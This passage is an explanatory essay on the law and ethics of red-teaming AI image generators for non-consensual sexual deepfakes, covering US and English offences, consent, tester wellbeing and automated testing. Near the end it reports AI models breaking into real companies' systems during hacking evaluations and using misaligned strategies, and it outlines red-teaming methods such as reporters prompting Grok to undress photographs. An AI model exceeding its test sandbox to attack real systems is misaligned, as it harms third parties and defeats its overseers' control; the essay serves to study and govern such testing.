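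The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an identifiable adult without consent. A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered by AI or other technology, that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from a real one. The person publishing it must also intend to cause harm or cause it in fact. The offence doesn't cover matters of public concern or anything the person depicted voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting. The maximum prison sentence is two years.

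The Act doesn't criminalise making such an image of an adult. A team that generates one privately, records the result and deletes the file doesn't commit this offence. Sending the image to a colleague is less clearly safe because, as Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out, the law doesn't define "publish". A court might decide that an email to one person doesn't count, but in a different context at least one federal court has treated Twitter direct messages as publishing.

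The Act exempts "a disclosure made reasonably and in good faith" for a "legitimate medical, scientific, or education purpose". It has similar exceptions for giving an image to the police and for reporting unlawful content. Showing the developer one image to prove a flaw would probably qualify. Printing it in a research paper would be much harder to defend, since a written description would usually be enough.

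Consent to making an image doesn't establish consent to publishing it, so a volunteer needs to agree to each separately. Grok's public account on X posts its pictures automatically, so a tester's first request to it could result in a published image. Prosecutors might then argue that the tester had used X to publish the image. Testers can easily avoid this risk by using a private chat.

Gibson and colleagues count 47 states with criminal laws on image-based sexual abuse, and the Congressional Research Service notes that some, such as New York's, expressly cover altered images. The laws the Service describes concern distribution, but a tester still has to check whether the relevant state also bans making the image.

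A depicted person may also have a civil claim. Since 2022, people have been able to sue in federal court over the disclosure of their intimate images, but whether this covers deepfakes is unsettled. The DEFIANCE Act would clearly cover them. CCDH (2026), which supports the bill, reports that the Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January but that no House committee had voted on it by late August. CCDH says the bill applies to images shared without consent, so a tester who shares nothing should face less risk under it.

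### The offences in England and Wales

In England and Wales, by contrast, a tester commits an offence just by making or requesting the image without consent or a reasonable belief in consent. These offences under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* took effect nine days after the last Reuters prompts. SWGfL, a British online-safety charity, says Scotland and Northern Ireland don't yet have a similar law.

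The offences apply only to images of "another person", so testers who use their own photographs don't commit them. Anyone else's consent can be general or specific to one image. If the person didn't consent, a court considers the steps the tester took to find out when it judges whether the tester's belief in consent was reasonable. A signed form is much better evidence for that belief than a colleague's joking agreement.

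Consent to the request is separate from consent to the image. When a request goes to a particular person or company, the depicted person must have agreed to it being sent there. The Act doesn't specify whether typing into a chatbot counts as a request to a person. Researchers would be sensible to assume that it does and to name the AI company on the consent form.

A reporter who repeats the Reuters method by telling the chatbot that a colleague hasn't agreed also leaves what looks like a confession in the company's records. The reporter therefore needs dated proof that the colleague had consented beforehand. Prosecutors have up to three years to bring a case, so the team should keep that proof for at least that long, even if it deletes the picture immediately.

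Some pictures in the Reuters test may not be illegal to make without consent today. The law covers images of people in an "intimate state", a term it borrows from the offence of sharing intimate images. Pictures of people in swimwear or underwear may meet that definition, so a tester would need to check before ruling them out.

A tester who lacks the depicted person's consent can try to prove a "reasonable excuse". Ministers must review how this defence works and publish the results within two years of the offences taking effect. Until courts interpret it, the best guide is probably whether the test needed to depict that particular person. Using a stranger's photograph would be very hard to excuse if the test would have worked with a volunteer's. The excuse would be stronger if a safeguard protected only famous people, none of them would volunteer, and the tester made one picture and deleted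 it. The planned defence for authorised testers could also cover such images.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make deepfake tools. The offence has no specific defence for research, and it covers any model that a reasonable person would consider intended for making deepfakes. A research team could try to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent, for example by keeping the model on an isolated computer. In the European Union, a ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026, according to Vergnolle.

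### Whether a volunteer can withdraw

A volunteer's consent can make a direct test lawful but may not be enough to make it ethical. A volunteer who changes their mind can stop further requests, and researchers can delete their own copies, but they can't delete the photograph and the results from the AI company's computers. Data-protection law may let the volunteer ask the company to delete them, but neither the volunteer nor the researchers can easily check that every copy is gone.

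Gibson and colleagues avoided this problem by uploading nothing, which was clearly right when testing anonymous websites with an interest in abuse. Uploading to a large company that regulators can investigate is less dangerous, but Grok's record was not reassuring. The consent form should therefore state that withdrawal may be incomplete. Researchers could also take a new photograph of the volunteer for the test instead of using a family picture, and wait a few days between the signature and the first upload.

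### Whether colleagues can refuse

Colleagues are easy to recruit but may find it hard to refuse. A junior reporter might worry that an editor will think less of anyone who declines, or might agree and then regret it once people they work with every day have seen the result. There is no sign that Reuters pressured anyone, but a promise that participation is voluntary would not by itself remove the problem.

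Someone outside the team could invite volunteers privately and tell the manager only how many had agreed. Each volunteer could then upload their own photograph and report whether the test succeeded. If the result needed confirming, one other person could check it, and nobody else would need to see the picture. Paid models with no other connection to the team would be freer to refuse than employees, unless the fee was so large that they felt unable to turn it down.

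### Whether the results apply to people who would never consent

An image generator can't detect whether the person in a photograph has consented, so if the photographs are similar and the requests are identical, there is no reason to expect different results for a volunteer and a stranger who hasn't consented. To that extent, results from tests on consenting adults also apply to people who haven't consented.

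Volunteers may differ from likely victims in ways that the system can detect. Six of the nine Reuters journalists were men, whereas most of the people in Grok's revealing pictures were women. A safeguard might recognise celebrities but not journalists, or work less well for some ethnic groups. ISD also notes that what counts as sexualised or degrading varies between cultures, including for women in Muslim and migrant communities. A test that counts only pictures of people in bikinis could miss one edited to remove a woman's headscarf.

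More varied volunteers would help with most of these differences, but fame is harder to study because few celebrities will agree to take part. Researchers could first ask for a harmless edit to a famous person's photograph, such as changing the colour of their coat. A refusal would suggest that the system generally restricts edits to that person's photographs. If the system changes the coat, researchers still won't know whether it would refuse a sexual request.

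Some people who object to deepfakes might still agree to a limited test. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Labour MP Jess Asato wants a court order requiring permanent safeguards against sexualised images of her. If she wins, someone might have to test Grok with her photograph to check that xAI has complied. She should be able to decide whether that test takes place, who runs it and what happens to any image it produces.

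### Invented faces

Computer-generated faces seem to avoid most of these difficulties. No real person is humiliated or needs to consent, and a team can make hundreds of faces of different ages and ethnicities. The American and English offences concern real people, so they shouldn't apply unless a face happens to resemble someone. The invented person must look clearly adult, because a realistic sexual image of an invented child can still be illegal. Choosing faces that look at least 40 would leave a sensible margin.

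The main weakness of testing with invented faces is that a company may deliberately treat invented people differently from real ones. X's restriction covered "images of real people in revealing clothing", so a bikini picture of an invented woman wouldn't necessarily break it. When Grok didn't comply with the reporters' requests, it sometimes produced a different, apparently artificial person. If a safeguard replaces real people with invented ones, a test that starts with an invented face can't show whether it works.

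A team could check this by sending the same requests with photographs of a few consenting adults and with invented faces of similar age and appearance. If the system treated both groups alike, the team could use invented faces for most of the remaining tests, such as comparisons between ethnic groups. If the system refused to alter the real photographs but altered the invented faces, the team would need volunteers for any further test of how well the system protects real people.

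## What each case assumes about the researcher

Adults can agree to appear in a test, so the person in the photograph decides whether it happens. In most of the other cases, somebody else decides. The table compares all eight cases. "Status" means who the tester is, and "conduct" means what the tester does.

| Case | Who approves beforehand | Who judges afterwards | Status or conduct | Harms covered | Who is left out |
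|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US human-subjects review | Ethics committee | Committee and funding agency | Conduct, in federally supported research | Harm to people the study contacts or whose private data it uses | Strangers in public photographs |
| Covert experiments on Linux and Reddit | Nobody for Linux; a committee with non-binding advice for Reddit | Universities, online communities and, for Linux, a conference | Conduct | Deception and wasted time | People who never agreed to take part |
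| Dual-use biology | Internal committee and national panel | Funding agencies | Conduct, in federally funded laboratories | Misuse of pathogens and biological toxins | People at risk from computer-only designs |
| AI companies' promises | Often the company | Usually the company | Both, depending on the promise | Mainly harm to the service and its users | Uninvited testers, and people depicted in outputs |
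| US hacking and copyright law | The computer's owner | Prosecutors and courts | Conduct | Break-ins and broken software locks | Many testers of bias and harmful content |
| UK testing defence | Ministers, who have authorised nobody yet | Police and courts | Status first, then conduct | CSAM, extreme pornography and NCII | Reporters and most universities |
| US CSAM law | Nobody | Prosecutors and courts | Conduct; Arkansas also requires status | Sexual images of real or realistic children | All testers, under federal law |
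| Sexual deepfakes of adults | The depicted person | Courts | Conduct | Harm to the depicted adult | In the US, people whose deepfakes stay private |

Most of these arrangements work badly for freelance reporters, because they have no ethics committee to approve the test, no university to vouch for it and little chance of getting a minister's authorisation. The rules also depend on five assumptions about testers, some of which are much more likely to be true than others.

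### That others can recognise a good purpose

Any protection for good-faith testing assumes that someone else can distinguish a tester from a person misusing the model. The requests themselves do little to show the difference. The Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their photographs had not consented, but a harasser might have typed the same thing.

The Justice Department's definition requires that people access a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, but most researchers also want a publication, a bounty or a better job. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release their prompts. A company therefore can't infer bad faith just because a tester didn't do what another tester would have done.

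Conduct is easier to check than motive. A careful tester can show a plan dated before the test, a small number of outputs, a report made promptly and a record of deletion. An impostor could produce the same evidence, but only by making few outputs, reporting them and deleting them, which would leave very little to misuse. But most of this evidence exists only after the test. That is acceptable when a company is deciding whether to sue, but too late when the output is an abuse image.

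### That an employer or university shows who is trustworthy

The Minnesota and Zurich researchers both worked for universities, so affiliation doesn't guarantee a well-designed test. Nor does affiliation guarantee a frank test. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to AI red teaming, at places including technology companies, outside testing firms and universities.

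One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. When another team found it could pause the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system, its leaders angrily ordered it to stop. An engineer at a shopping platform said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst. Testers were often too junior to resist this kind of pressure. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

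The sample is small, more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and nobody could check their accounts. The study can't show how common such pressure is, but it shows that a tester's employer may have the most to lose from an honest result. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, add that employees may be unable to refuse a testing assignment and that confidentiality agreements may stop them from raising concerns publicly.

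Affiliation still has some value because it provides accountability. A university can store files securely, discipline its staff and answer a complaint from someone depicted in an output. A freelancer could be held accountable in other ways, for example by testing under an agreement with a non-profit that holds the files.

### That an output does no harm while it is contained

For offensive text that depicts nobody, or a list of toxic molecules that nobody has made, this assumption is mostly right.

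The assumption also depends on the containment working, and a company may not notice when it fails. The three break-ins covered in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) are an example. According to Cohen and colleagues, the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

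The earliest break-in was in April. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, suspended its hacking tests that day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The review covered more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Evidence of that first break-in had therefore been in Anthropic's records for about three months before the review found it.

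Sexual images raise the harder question of whether a picture can wrong somebody who never learns of it. One view is that a harm has to make some difference to a person's life, and a deleted file makes none. US federal law is close to this view for adults, since it punishes publishing a deepfake but not making one. However, a man who secretly films his neighbour undressing has wronged her even if he never shows anyone the film. The comparison is imperfect because a deepfake doesn't reveal her real body, but both acts use her for a sexual picture without her consent. English law is closer to this second view, that making the picture can itself wrong her.

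The second view seems more convincing, partly because the tester has usually seen even a "contained" picture, and the AI company may keep a copy. Containment helps limit the harm, but a committee shouldn't treat it as a substitute for consent.

### That the work doesn't harm the tester

A red teamer has to imagine being a harasser or a trafficker, think of what that person would ask for, and then judge the result, whereas a content moderator reviews what other people have made. Gillespie and colleagues argue that red teaming can cause moral injury, the distress people feel after acting against their own values. They draw on earlier research, including a study with some of the limited data on testers.

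For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI, and interviewed 22. One tester had read white supremacist blogs to learn how the bloggers write. Participants described guilt, intrusive thoughts and being constantly on guard. Testers could feel worse about themselves as they got better at making a model misbehave.

Only nine of the study's survey respondents and seven of its interviewees did red teaming. Across the whole survey, people rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. The study is good evidence that some testers suffer, but not good evidence of how many do.

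*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured testers before and after the work. Its 20 testers were students and graduates of South Korean regional universities, whom other Koreans often stereotype as inferior. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce such stereotypes. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful.

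| Measure | Change after testing | Size of change (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative mood | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive mood | No significant change | – |

Cohen's d here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart and shame. Yet 14 of the 20 said the session was too short, and the work gave participants a sense of agency.

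The study had no comparison group, so some of the change might have come from spending 45 minutes thinking about a painful subject, whether or not an AI was involved. The second set of measurements came straight after the task, and nobody later reported lasting distress. The researchers had also screened out seven applicants with signs of trauma, so an employer who screens less carefully might see worse reactions.

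An ethics board approved this study because the testers were its subjects. They received a warning, could stop at any time on full pay, and had access to free counselling. If a company had hired the same 20 people to do the same work, human-subjects rules would not normally have applied. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' interviews offered no formal psychological support. At one, managers gradually moved the review of AI pornography from men to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

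People also have to feel able to use the support they are offered. All nine red teamers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had access to professional help, but only five had used it. Gillespie and colleagues warn against concluding that the others didn't need it, since stigma or fear for their jobs may keep people from seeking help.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) draws remedies from other professions. Actors have routines for leaving a role behind, so a tester might use a separate computer profile for the work and talk it over with colleagues afterwards. Social workers do better with a varied caseload, and war photographers learn to recognise their own early signs of stress. These ideas are sensible and inexpensive, but the paper has no new data on whether they help testers.

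Pendse and colleagues also cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. They showed physical signs of stress even when the character communicated only by text, though less than when they could see and hear it. Knowing that a chatbot isn't a person may therefore only partly protect a tester from stress.

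Warning testers beforehand is the simplest safeguard, but the warnings are hard to write. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) drew on design sessions with 15 task creators, 11 workers and three representatives of the platforms that connect them. It found tension over how specific a warning should be. A vague warning doesn't give workers a real choice. For sexual or violent images, testers should at least know the category and likely number, and be able to decline without losing other work.

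### That a person chooses each act

Automation could spare testers much of this. In a typical automated test, an attacking model writes a request, the model under test answers it, and a third model scores the answer for harm. The attacking model then uses the score to write a better request. This can repeat thousands of times overnight, and a researcher may read only the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

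*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends relying mainly on automated tools and saving human experts for the most complex or novel attacks. However, 11 of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which some called inaccurate.

Those inaccuracies matter when nobody reads the outputs. Suppose a run produces 10,000 answers and the scoring model passes 9,900 as harmless. A researcher reads 300 of these at random and finds no mistakes. By the rule of three, up to about 1% of the passed answers could still be harmful, so the server may hold up to 99 harmful answers that nobody has read. If the answers are pictures, one of them might show a recognisable person or an apparent child.

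It isn't obvious who is legally responsible for an output that nobody chose or saw. Just Security explains that criminal law traditionally assumes a human agent who can be blamed. In the United States, a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes a break-in. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in British law too, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do such damage should be a crime.

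The legal site Above the Law compares OpenAI's test to a crash test, which doesn't become a crime just because engineers removed the brakes. But it also says that excusing the harm because a machine caused it is unsatisfying.

It helps to separate the outputs a test is designed to produce from everything else the models do. A researcher who starts an automated run to obtain sexual deepfakes is responsible for each one, even though the attacking model chose the words, because obtaining them was the purpose of the run. Someone who sets a hidden camera to take a picture every minute is likewise responsible for all the pictures, including the ones they never look at.

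Break-ins during a hacking test are different, because the researchers wanted the models to stay inside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company's models resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Responsibility in these cases depends on whether the people who approved and ran the test took reasonable precautions. Anthropic's break-ins involved an outside testing partner, but the company said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good rule for companies in general, because otherwise each can assume the other has checked the connection.

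The law may also give researchers a reason not to look at the outputs. US law punishes people who knowingly possess CSAM, so a team might hope that leaving the files unopened will protect it. This is risky, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. It would be safer to make one person responsible for the run, stop it automatically at the first harmful output, and set a date for deleting any unread files.

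### Permission, excuse and repair

People who agree that a tester meant well may still disagree about what follows. One view is that a good purpose makes the test permissible. Another is that the test remains wrong but the tester deserves little or no blame. A third is that the test may be the right thing to do, but the tester may still owe something to the person depicted.

The best argument for permission is that purpose and circumstances can change what an act is. A surgeon and an attacker both cut people, but nobody thinks the surgeon did wrong and needs forgiving. If one picture, seen by one tester and then deleted, leads a company to fix a generator that would have made fake nude images of thousands of women, the tester has protected people, quite possibly including the woman in the picture.

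But a surgeon normally has the patient's consent. The argument also requires the test to be necessary and the harm to be small compared with the benefit, so good intentions aren't enough. A sincere researcher who makes 300 unnecessary deepfakes has the same intentions as a careful one who makes a single picture.

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished justifications from excuses in 1956. A person who justifies an act denies that it was wrong, while a person who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but denies full responsibility. The case for only excusing testers is that it keeps the rule simple. Nobody may make sexual images of people without their consent, and a court can be lenient with a researcher who did so for a decent reason. The person depicted is also officially told that what happened to her was wrong.

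Excuses suit accidents, such as when a chatbot returns an abuse image after an innocent request, but they are a poor fit for planned research. An ethics committee has to decide before the test, and it can't reasonably approve something it considers wrong on the grounds that the researchers will be easy to forgive.

The case for repair starts from an example by the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin, eats the owner's food and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker was right to do it but should still pay for the furniture. A Minnesota court reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), where a crew had kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm. The court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay for the damage to the dock. By the same reasoning, society may need to run a test on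 somebody who hasn't agreed to it, but that person shouldn't bear the harm alone.

Harm to a person's dignity is much harder to repair than damage to property. Researchers who produce a deepfake of a real woman might delete the picture, make sure the company fixes the flaw, and offer her an explanation, an apology or compensation. But if she would never have discovered the deepfake, telling her about it may upset her more than the picture itself did. If the researchers don't tell her, they are deciding, in their own interest, that she is better off not knowing.

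Repair still seems the best account of tests on people who haven't agreed. It explains why even a necessary test should produce as little as possible, and why a company's waiver or a prosecutor's leniency shouldn't cancel the depicted person's claim. It also gives researchers a good reason to find volunteers, because the team owes volunteers only what it promised them. A person outside the team should decide whether to tell someone afterwards, and a committee should settle this before the test begins.

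### One test on three people

Suppose a federally funded university team in the United States wants to know whether a commercial image generator will digitally undress people. The team plans to test it on images of a consenting adult, then a politician, then someone who appears to be a child.

**The consenting adult.** The volunteer is a human subject because the team interacts with them. The ethics committee reviews the plan and the consent form. Making the picture isn't a federal crime, though the team should check state law. In England, the volunteer's consent would prevent an offence, provided it covers the request to the company. The company can still close the team's account, even if it has adopted HackerOne's promise not to sue.

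The volunteer should look clearly adult, because English law treats an AI-made image as showing a child if that is the main impression it gives, even if the original photograph was of a 25-year-old.

**The politician.** The team copies a photograph from a public website. The politician is probably not a human subject, so the committee may have nothing to review, although the university can still require the politician's consent. Making the picture privately is still not a federal crime, and the exception for scientific disclosures would probably let the team show it to the developer. But the politician might have a civil claim, and HackerOne's promise would probably not cover the test.

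In England, the team would commit an offence unless it could prove a reasonable excuse, and no minister has yet authorised a tester. The team should first request a harmless edit of the politician's photograph. If that doesn't answer the question, it should ask the politician for permission. If the test instead involves a fake picture of the politician taking a bribe, the laws on sexual images don't apply, and the main risk comes from publishing the picture.

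**The apparent child.** The team should not run this test in either country, because requesting the image may be a crime even if the model refuses, and neither country yet protects university researchers who make such requests. The ethics committee can't change that. If the child is invented, the committee has no human subject to protect, and a parent's consent doesn't make an image of a real child legal. The team can use a proxy test instead.

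An apparent child could still turn up in one of the other two tests. The US defence for people who possess fewer than three images might then help, but only if the team meets its conditions. The team should therefore get legal advice before uploading any photographs.
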